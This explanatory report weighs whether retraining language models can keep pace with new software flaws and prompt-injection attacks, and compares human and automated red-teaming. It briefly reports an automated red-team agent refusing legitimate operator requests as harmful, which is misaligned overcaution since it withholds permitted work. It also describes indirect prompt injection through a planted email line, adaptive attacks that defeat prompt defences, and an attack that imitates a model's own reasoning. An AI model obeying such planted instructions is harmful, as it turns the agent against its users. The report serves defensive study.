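# Whether Training Can Keep Pace with New Vulnerabilities, and What Human Red-Teaming Adds

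## Vulnerabilities, training cutoffs and red-teaming

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner did not intend. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, guard against vulnerabilities partly by training on known software flaws and known attacks on AI systems until the models handle those examples correctly. The examples are collected only up to some date, and new flaws and attacks keep appearing after that. Developers therefore also pay people and build programs to attack their systems before anyone hostile does, which is called red-teaming.

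### Flaws in code and weaknesses of agents

The word "vulnerability" covers two problems here. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary code. CVE Program's *Terminology*, the glossary of an international effort to catalogue such flaws, requires that someone be able to exploit the flaw to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A language model may find or miss such a flaw when a programmer asks for a review. It may also introduce one when the programmer asks for new code.

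An agent vulnerability is a weakness in the AI system itself. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file and sending a reply. An attacker may be able to steer the agent even if every line of the surrounding program is correct, because the agent acts on ordinary language and the attacker can supply some of it. Engineers can usually repair a software vulnerability by rewriting particular lines of code, but they cannot repair a model this way because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training sets together.

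Both problems occur in the software that runs agents. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat analysts tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of which became public in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, where attackers can use planted instructions to reach a component that runs code. Patching the framework fixes the flaw in its code but does not change how likely the model is to follow planted instructions.

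### A software flaw from discovery to patch

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-109618. *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), a hosting company's guide, explains that PHP could run out of memory while setting up a request and stop with some internal data half-built. The clean-up code then treated that data as complete. An attacker who could trigger this over the web could run commands on the server without logging in.

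ITmedia's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that in 2024 a developer working through the findings of a security audit noticed signs of the out-of-memory problem. Nobody knew of a way to attack it at the time. Each proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on outside extensions, and the maintainers could not agree on one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 at the PHP Foundation's request, using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working route to remote code execution, and OpenAI's researchers independently identified the same cause that day. The maintainers released the repair ten weeks later, on 21 October, a day earlier than planned because details had leaked.

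Attackers had already begun trying to exploit the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) describes an attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October on a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attacks. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists settings that reduce site owners' exposure, but says that only an update is a complete solution.

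CVE-2026-109618 refers to an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. Each CVE identifier refers to one specific flaw, so that people know they are discussing the same one. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, someone discovers a potential flaw, an authorised body assigns it an identifier and adds a description and references, and the programme publishes the record. NIST, the US standards institute, copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database and adds severity scores and the type of weakness.

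Those types are listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product. PHP's October release also fixed CVE-2026-109619, a flaw of the type "use-after-free", in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps a reference to it, and later follows that reference to memory that now holds something else. The same type occurs in unrelated software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a use-after-free in the Linux kernel, where one connection's logoff can free a user record that another connection is still using. When PHP's maintainers patched 18 further flaws on 19 November 2026, at least five were use-after-free errors, according to the list in Infosecurity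 Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Because the same types recur in new CVEs, a model may be able to learn the type in training.

A zero-day is a software vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. Kumari, in *Google reports its first discovery of a zero-day exploit*, traces the name to the number of days the maker has had to prepare a fix. The PHP flaw was no longer strictly a zero-day by 17 October, because its maintainers had known of the danger for two months, although ordinary site owners could not yet install a repair. The Linux flaw fits the term better. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes discovering it before the kernel's developers knew of it, using OpenAI's o3 model through its programming interface with no other tools.

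Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, or nearly 350 a day, Help Net Security reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the source of those figures, links part of the change in pace to AI. The count is an imperfect measure of danger. Google's analysts saw attackers use only 0.23% of the year's disclosed flaws, and some serious flaws never receive a CVE identifier because cloud providers often fix their own services without requesting one.

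### An attack on an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary paragraph about a meeting, then a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary with a remark about the weather. If the summary ends with one, the stranger has controlled a small part of the agent's behaviour without having access to the agent.

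This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It works because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text, so the model has to infer which instructions to follow. The weather remark is harmless, but an agent with wider permissions might delete files or send private data to a third party.

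*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its designer forbids, whereas the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Much of the research on defences treats the two together, but some results for one may not carry over to the other.

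### Training, cutoffs and the available fixes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large collection of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The later stages cost much less than pretraining, and developers can repeat them on a finished model.

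The training cutoff is the date after which developers added nothing to the training data. If a model's cutoff is in December 2025, its training data contains no record of the PHP flaws or any other CVE from 2026. Someone can still paste a new advisory into its prompt, and a model that has learned how use-after-free errors arise may recognise one in code it has never processed. Much of the argument over retraining depends on how far such generalisation goes, which is an empirical question.

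A training-time fix changes a model's weights through further training to try to remove a weakness. For example, a developer can train the model on known software flaws to make it better at detecting them. Public records provide the training data. The entry for the Linux flaw links to the corrected kernel code, so a developer can pair the code from before and after the patch and train the model to tell the two versions apart.

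Another kind trains the model to write safer code. The developer asks for programs, checks the results with tests or analysis tools, and rewards the versions that pass. Much public code contains flaws, and a model that has learned from it will tend to reproduce them unless something counteracts this. The checks can also become outdated, since the developer can only reward the absence of flaws that the tools can detect.

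For agents, the corresponding fix is adversarial training, or training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developer plants instructions in documents, pairs each document with the response the user wanted, and trains the model towards that response. Nasr and colleagues examined three such defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, whose designers produced the training attacks partly with hand-written rules and partly by automated optimisation. The premise is that a sufficiently varied set of attacks will teach the model to resist attacks outside the set.

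All three need someone to notice the new threat, gather examples, retrain, test and release, and each step takes time. A fix outside the model, such as the PHP update, doesn't change the model's weights. Other examples are a permission limit that stops an email agent from sending anything without approval, a filter that screens incoming documents, and a supply of fresh reference data, such as this week's CVE records, for the model to consult as it works. These fixes can be quicker to install, but they are not necessarily stronger. Two defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these defences, the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded in as few as 1% of test scenarios. When the researchers ran a search that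 adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 95%.

Because of that gap, researchers distinguish a fixed list of old attacks from an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. If few attacks from the fixed list succeed, that may show only that the defence's designers had seen the list or a similar one.

### What red-teamers do

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company organises a campaign with outside human testers. Staff first identify plausible threats and choose testers to match, such as chemists, security specialists or speakers of particular languages. They then decide which version of the model to give them. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal the model's raw capabilities, but not gaps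 in safeguards added later. Next, staff provide an interface, instructions and a format for recording results. Afterwards they sort the findings, judge which break existing policy and which need a new one, and turn the useful examples into automated tests for later models.

Within a campaign, testers work mostly by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that human and automated attackers share: propose candidate attacks, score them, select the best, and update the method. In automated red-teaming, a program or model carries out the loop. Some programs mutate and recombine promising attacks, in a process like natural selection. Others train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. A few use the target's internal calculations to find which wording changes would help, but this requires access to the weights, which outside attackers normally lack.

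An automated attacker rewarded only for success can settle on one trick and repeat it. In OpenAI's 2024 design, one model brainstormed goals for the attacks and a second learned to achieve them. The reward combined a check for success on the specific goal with a bonus for differing from earlier attempts. OpenAI added the bonus because earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that failed. Those systems are now two years old, so they illustrate the method better than they indicate what current attackers can do.

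Two measures of the results, attack success rate and coverage, are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack works. Coverage is the share of a system's distinct weaknesses that a testing method finds. A program that exploits the same weakness ten thousand times has a high success rate but very poor coverage. Coverage is also much harder to establish, because nobody has a complete list of a system's weaknesses.

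WTOP (2026) traces red-teaming to the Cold War military, from which it spread to computer security and then to AI. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" that tried to break into its Multics operating system, and The CyberWire regards the method in his 1972 report as the basis of penetration testing today. Penetration testers look for any flaw they can find, while a red team imitates a particular kind of adversary and also tests how well the defenders respond. Anderson's own report, however, argued against relying on tiger teams to make a system secure, on the ground that security added after the fact has little chance of working, as SEL's *Seminal Papers in Cybersecurity* notes. The chairman's memorandum to the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* called the US military's record with red teams "mixed at best".

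### The two disputes

One dispute is over whether retraining can keep up with new flaws and attacks. It concerns both whether a model whose training examples end in one year can find the next year's software flaws and avoid writing them, and whether an agent trained to resist known attacks will resist new ones. The other dispute is over whether human testers find agent failures that automated testing misses, or whether programs can now find the same failures faster and at lower cost. The answer to the second affects the first, because developers can train only against failures that someone has found, and the attacks that testers discover become examples for the next round of adversarial training.

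## The case that training trails new threats and people must keep testing

One side in these disputes holds that training will always trail new threats, so developers must restrict what a model can do and keep paying people to attack it. Security consultants, government advisers and researchers at AI companies have each supplied parts of this argument. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Training data records only the flaws and attacks that someone has already disclosed.
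2. Collecting examples, training, testing and releasing a model all take time, and new threats appear meanwhile.
3. The attacker can study the finished defence and choose an attack to suit it.
4. A language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions, so no finite list of corrections closes the hole.
5. Security therefore needs limits outside the model, and testers who can invent what no dataset holds.

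Some of these steps are close to being true by definition. Others depend on how current models behave, and could stop being true.

### What training data leaves out

In *The Symmetry Problem*, van der Baan (2026) expects AI security tools for attack and defence to miss the same flaws because they learn from the same records. These are CVE databases, research papers, conference talks and bug bounty reports, which cover flaws that people have "found, named, documented, and published". They rarely include flaws that are peculiar to one application or too complicated to summarise. Van der Baan is a consultant at NCC Group, a security firm that sells testing by people.

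*The Cartographer's Advantage* (van der Baan, 2026) gives an anecdote about a tester who spent three days on an online shop after automated scanners had found nothing serious. Three teams had built the shopping cart over four years, and a customer who took certain steps in a certain order could make a 15% discount apply repeatedly. The flaw came from how the teams' assumptions combined, and no CVE entry described it.

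Training may fall further behind new threats. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* predicts that specialists will move their most advanced attack research into private forums, where AI developers cannot collect it. It mentions only modest early signs, such as conference speakers who explain a technique but withhold the code.

A dataset cannot contain a flaw that nobody had found when collection ended. The word "disclosed" in step 1 is no longer quite accurate, though, because developers now generate attacks of their own. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an in-house automated attacker whose attacks the company used to train GPT-5.6. A more accurate step 1 would be that training data contains only what some person or program has found.

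Even then, a model won't necessarily miss whatever its training data lacks. A pupil can learn to add from a set of worked sums that leaves out most sums. Microsoft's red team found such generalisation in the company's Phi-3.5 models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later stages of training were in English only, yet the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In software, o3 found the Linux flaw before any catalogue had an entry for it.

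*The Cartographer's Advantage* replies that a model forming new hypotheses still reasons "from within its training distribution". This is true if it means only that a model's abilities come from its training, but a person's abilities come from experience too. If it means that models cannot find new types of flaw, it is a prediction that experiments can test. Van der Baan's evidence is thin. The confirmed finds in 2024 from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, were all memory errors, but a tool aimed mainly at C code would produce that pattern whatever its training. He also cites a benchmark second-hand in which AI testers' success rate was about 87% on known CVEs and 13% in realistic conditions, but realistic targets may be harder for reasons other than novelty.

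### The delay before a fix

Retraining takes time, though how much the delay matters is less clear. Part of the delay comes from labelling. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that an experienced analyst may need hours to weeks to examine one suspicious program in detail, whereas a radiologist labels a scan in 16 minutes at most. Retraining is also expensive, and *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) warns that it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material.

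Companies that build on someone else's model often have to wait for the vendor to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) gives this as one reason companies had resolved only 38.4% of the serious flaws testers found in their AI applications, the lowest share for any type of system. The other reasons were that too few staff understand both security and AI, and that most projects are new. The share of flaws resolved had still nearly doubled in a year. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells such tests.

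Attackers now first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released, according to Czarniak (2026) in *Demystifying AI Exploits*.

But that figure counts against ordinary patching as much as against retraining, and organisations are also slow to install patches. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites Verizon's finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and suggests that installing fixes may now be the critical delay. Retraining is therefore slower than an ideal fix, but not necessarily slower than patching in practice.

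Fresh reference data can also make up for old weights, as *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) notes in a survey of automated penetration testers. *Trident* (2026) had a Gemini model with a training cutoff of January 2025 write detection rules from malware samples first seen in 2026. The rules did about as well on other 2026 samples as the researchers' earlier rules did on older malware. The researchers had to supply the fresh samples, so the experiment supports the call for fixes outside the model. It also suggests that a model with old weights can still be useful against new threats.

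### The attacker moves second

Nasr and colleagues take their main principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues add the assumption that the enemy has plenty of computing power. On this view, we should judge a defence by how well it performs against the best attack anyone can devise for it, and its average performance against old attacks is weak evidence of its quality.

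After the developer releases a defence, the attacker picks the attack that succeeds most often against it. That attack succeeds at least as often as any attack on an old list, because the attacker could have used the list too. So a test with old attacks can understate the danger but cannot overstate it.

A test with an adaptive attacker can also understate a model's vulnerability. In an experiment in *AutoPI* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. It withstood an attacker confined to one technique, planting text that imitates the structure of a conversation, in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search had missed strong attacks.

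Generalisation that is good enough for most users can still fail against an attacker. Most users of machine learning care about the average case, so a model that handles 99% of new examples is a good one for them. An attacker looks for the remaining 1% and can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why Nasr and colleagues write that security cannot rely on "good faith" generalisation.

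An attacker who moves second can still lose. People who attack modern encryption also move second and know the method in full, but they fail because success would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this, so they base their case against language model defences on test results. They attacked 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also note an exception in image recognition, where training against the strongest attacks that could be found at each round has produced real robustness, though only to the kinds of attack searched for.

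A developer can also train its model again after attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that has access to the target's private reasoning, which outsiders lack. OpenAI aims to find new attacks and train against them before anyone else finds them. Whether it can do so depends on who searches better, which isn't determined by who acts first.

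### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The fourth step is that language models have no barrier against planted instructions comparable to the mathematical one that protects encryption. The best-known statement of this claim is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security. It compares planted instructions, known as prompt injection, with SQL injection, a problem that engineers have largely solved.

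SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database may execute part of that text as a command, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and sending the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database then never treats that text as a command, so the protection covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of.

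A language model has no such gap to fill. In the example of the stranger's email, the request and the planted line form one stream of text, and the model only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. David C argues that training, delimiters and filters all try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it.

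The NCSC therefore recommends a different comparison, the "confused deputy" flaw, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with many privileges into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects the risk to remain. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them. The NCSC fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to their products.

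Sander Schulhoff, a co-author of the paper by Nasr and colleagues, writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain," and that the number of possible prompts has a million zeros. Parameterised queries handle an unlimited number of possible SQL inputs, so the number of prompts proves little by itself. But parameterised queries work by rule, whereas adversarial training works by example, and more examples do not always help. In three of four tests described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the agent retrained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack.

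Step 4 combines a fact about current models, that they have no built-in boundary, with a claim that training cannot create a dependable one. The claim is empirical, and the NCSC hedges it, writing that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. Bullwinkel and colleagues come closer to a proof by citing a result that if a model gives an output any nonzero probability, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. But the result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, and an attacker has limited time and money. Microsoft's team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than its reward is worth.

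Microsoft's team hopes that engineers will mostly contain prompt injection, as they did the buffer overflow, an old type of memory error. The NCSC would object that computers, unlike language models, handle data and instructions differently, which gave engineers a distinction to enforce. The hope is more reasonable if most of the protection comes from safeguards around the model, which the team also wants.

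OpenAI, which relies heavily on retraining, also says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, the attacker the model was trained against. The two sides largely agree that some vulnerability will remain, but disagree about how far training can reduce it.

### From the model's limits to human testers

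If there is always a chance that a model will obey a planted instruction, its owner should limit the damage it could do by obeying. The NCSC advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain those tools with ordinary code. It adds that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too high.

One argument for human testers comes from the experience of Microsoft's red team, which had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked at least as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and that the most effective attacks combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, testers used hand-written injections in stages to extract private user data. Benchmarks could not replace this work because they measure only harms that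 someone has already defined. New capabilities and products also bring new harms, so the team concludes that the work will never be complete.

Microsoft's team also automates much of its testing. Its toolkit, PyRIT, lets the team try more attacks and estimate how often each failure occurs. It keeps people involved for their expertise in fields such as medicine, their knowledge of other languages and cultures, and their emotional intelligence, which helps them judge, for example, how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

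Most of these are reasons to want human judgement, not reasons to have people invent attacks. They also apply more to harmful content than to hijacked agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves observe that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to assess. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent an email it should not have. People may still have to check what machines report about software. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% with the newest models. The rate fell once the company had trained the model on the environment it was searching.

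The first four steps of the argument show that developers need attacks that existing datasets lack, but not that people must invent them. That conclusion also requires the premise that people can invent attacks that machines cannot. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas produced strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming, and GPT-Red later succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one comparison, against 13% for human testers. OpenAI still uses human testers alongside GPT-Red.

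People who hold this position differ on that premise. Van der Baan states it without a time limit: "AI can only discover what its training data allows it to discover." Nasr and colleagues, whose human testers had beaten an automated search, say only that people remain a valuable complement "at least for now". In May 2026 Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-creator of PyRIT, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) that skilled people still outperformed his newer testing agent on novel chains of exploits and on targets with little history of attacks, though nobody had formally compared the two.

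Nicholas Carlini, another co-author of the paper by Nasr and colleagues, has since said that models have found a kind of Linux flaw he had never found himself (*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*). He attributes this to scale. In a podcast remark quoted in rob137's *fun toys* (2026), he says he would still beat the model on a short, self-contained piece of code but cannot read every file in the Linux kernel.

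Schulhoff accepts that training cannot fix the vulnerability, but he still doubts the value of most red-teaming. He argues that because every model can be broken, another demonstration of this teaches a company nothing. He wants testers to focus on where a model connects to other software, such as its access to data and its ability to run code. Schulhoff sells red-teaming courses and services, so this advice runs partly against his commercial interest.

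## The case that automated testing and retraining can stay ahead

People who expect developers to keep up accept much of what the other side reports about current models, and they do not claim that a language model has a firm boundary between data and instructions. They argue that new flaws are mostly new instances of old types, so a model that has learned the types can handle flaws it has never seen. They also argue that a developer can find attacks before outsiders do and train its models to resist them.

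### New flaws of old types

In April 2026 Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser, with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company has so far found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model cannot. The model also found nothing that an elite human researcher would have missed. Mozilla therefore doubts that future models will find entirely new forms of flaw. People design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct, and Mozilla thinks this limits how strange its defects can be. It calls the defects "finite" and expects defenders to be able to find them all.

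Records of real attacks give the argument some support. Maddie Stone tracked zero-days for Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws. Stone (2021) found in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public, and that the vast majority involved memory corruption. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in 2022 by mid-June were variants of previously patched flaws. Over 40% of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*.

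Those counts use a strict test, since a variant must closely resemble one particular earlier flaw. Broader types of flaw recur even more. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, is again first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL injection is second, although engineers learned how to prevent it long ago. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that MITRE compiled the list from the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVEs. MITRE (2025) notes many changes of rank and some new entries, but a type that is new to the top 25 may already have been well known.

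How much this helps depends on the type of flaw. A reader who can follow the code can often spot a use-after-free error. But to find missing authorisation, which rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's list, a tester has to know whom the owner meant to let in. The repeated discount in van der Baan's anecdote was a flaw of this second type. It would fit a general category such as faulty business logic, but knowing the category would not have told anyone which steps to try. The zero-day counts are also incomplete, because they cover only detected attacks, and defenders may more easily notice attacks that resemble old ones.

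A model could make up for some of this by exploring each program as a person would. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents in one repeated cycle of work to look for flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, firmware and web applications. It reports that the same cycle carried over to all of these targets, which is evidence that a model's skill isn't confined to one kind of program, though not yet evidence that it finds new types of flaw.

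Mozilla's description of defects as "finite" is true of any fixed program, but Firefox keeps changing, and each change can add defects. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code may outgrow human comprehension, in which case bugs could become more complex as fast as models get better at finding them. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a Schneier on Security post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but assumes they can write patches and get them to users quickly. PHP's maintainers knew of their flaw for two months and still released the patch after the first attempted attack.

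The argument from old types is weaker for agents, and OpenAI does not rely on it. In its GPT-Red paper, OpenAI accepts Nasr and colleagues' point about attackers who adapt, and adds that collections of known attacks are so small that a model can quickly overfit to them. It responds by continually producing new attacks.

### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI gives several reasons for expecting to stay ahead of attackers. One is that it has full access to its own models, including the reasoning it hides from users. OpenAI says that when its automated attacker for the Atlas browser tests a planted instruction in simulation, the attacker receives a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions. An outsider usually learns only that the attack failed. The record can show whether the agent overlooked the instruction or read it and rejected it, and these failures call for different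 changes to the attack. GPT-Red can often also access the probability the target assigned to each piece of its output, which helps it judge which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

OpenAI also knows its own defences, which outsiders have to work out by trial and error. It has far more computing power than most attackers, and spent roughly as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that an outsider could not easily train such an attacker. OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

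The last reason is that the attacker is a language model, so it improves as the underlying models improve. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and the more resistant GPT-5.6 should give the next attacker harder practice. OpenAI calls this cycle a "flywheel" and believes human testers cannot sustain it alone, because their campaigns take too long and yield too few training examples.

These advantages are real, but some are likely to last longer than others. Access to the weights is an advantage only while they stay private, because attackers can study a published model as closely as its developer can. Knowledge of the defences also depends on secrecy, and under Kerckhoffs's principle designers should not rely on the enemy's ignorance. Better base models help outsiders too, since anyone can build an attacker from a public model. That leaves computing power and whatever lead OpenAI's internal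 attacker has over the attackers that others can build.

One episode gives an idea of the size of that lead. GPT-Red discovered an attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning so that the model treats a false claim as something it has already checked. MIT Technology Review reports that at around the same time, a team with no connection to OpenAI came up with a very similar attack on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, for a hackathon OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack before the other team first described its version publicly. Even so, a small group found much the same attack without OpenAI's computing power.

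GPT-Red also leaves gaps that outsiders could exploit. It is weak at attacks that take several turns of conversation, which human attackers would have little trouble carrying out, and at attacks that use images. OpenAI says GPT-Red has trained less on both.

### A catalogue too large for one person

Advocates of automation add that there are already more known attacks than people can try by hand. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that draws on more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 "transforms", which rephrase a request, for example by translating it. Pairing every strategy with every transform gives over 20,000 combinations for a single goal. At one minute each, a tester would need about eight working weeks to try them all, and many strategies take several rounds of conversation. In the paper's test, one operator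 told the agent in ordinary language what to probe, and it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours.

All three authors work for Dreadnode, which supplies the agent's platform, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their test used only three attack types and five transforms, a selection that a person with a script could manage, so it supports the argument less than the size of the catalogue suggests. The target, as Help Net Security points out, was a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the success rate of about 85% is weak evidence about newer systems. The agent also sometimes refused to prepare an attack because its underlying model classified the operator's request as harmful, a problem that human testers do not have.

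The argument is stronger on breadth and cost. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a 2025 study of a university network, reports that some versions of its agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But running through a catalogue of attacks finds weaknesses to known techniques, and Dheekonda and colleagues accept that no fixed catalogue can be complete. GPT-Red is more relevant to the claim that machines can find new attacks, because OpenAI rewards it for any attack that succeeds.

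### Three senses of "keeping pace"

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully "solve" prompt injection. It compares the problem to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated, and says it aims to keep making attacks harder. Its paper on GPT-Red calls robustness "far from solved" and expresses only a hope of keeping pace. Whether this position is plausible therefore depends on what "keeping pace" means, and its defenders use the phrase in at least three senses.

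In the strictest sense, a developer keeps pace if it removes every vulnerability before anyone can use it. Mozilla now considers this possible for software. It says the industry used to regard zero exploits as unrealistic and instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. OpenAI does not claim that zero exploits is possible for agents.

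In a weaker sense, a developer keeps pace if attacks succeed less often with each new model. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. But the number of victims can grow even as the success rate falls. If a company halves the rate while attackers make three times as many attempts, successful attacks rise by half. A stronger attacker may also push the rate back up.

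In the third sense, a developer keeps pace if a successful attack costs the attacker more than it is worth. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker expects to pay *c*/*p* per success, and expects to lose money if the reward is smaller. OpenAI reports that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in a test with planted instructions, which means more than 25 attempts per success. Retraining raises the cost per success by lowering *p*, and cutting *p* to a sixth would multiply that cost by six. But if an attempt is an automated email, *c* is close to zero, and even thousands of attempts may be cheap. To raise *c*, a developer needs measures outside the model, such as blocking accounts that send attacks. Permission limits can reduce the reward.

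For agents, then, the defensible claim is that attacks will become rarer and harder to carry out. The NCSC could accept this and still say prompt injection will never go away. The practical disagreement is over how much to let an agent do in the meantime. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. For now, it advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task allows it, check its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions.

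### Mixed views

People can trust retraining without trusting machines to do all the testing. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that training an attacker and its targets against each other is a good approach and calls OpenAI's results "very promising". She also expects human expertise to remain very important, and tells MIT Technology Review that it would help to know where human testing is most needed. OpenAI also draws on human expertise, sometimes giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and having it search for all the variations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise favours using machines for speed and scale and people for strategic oversight.

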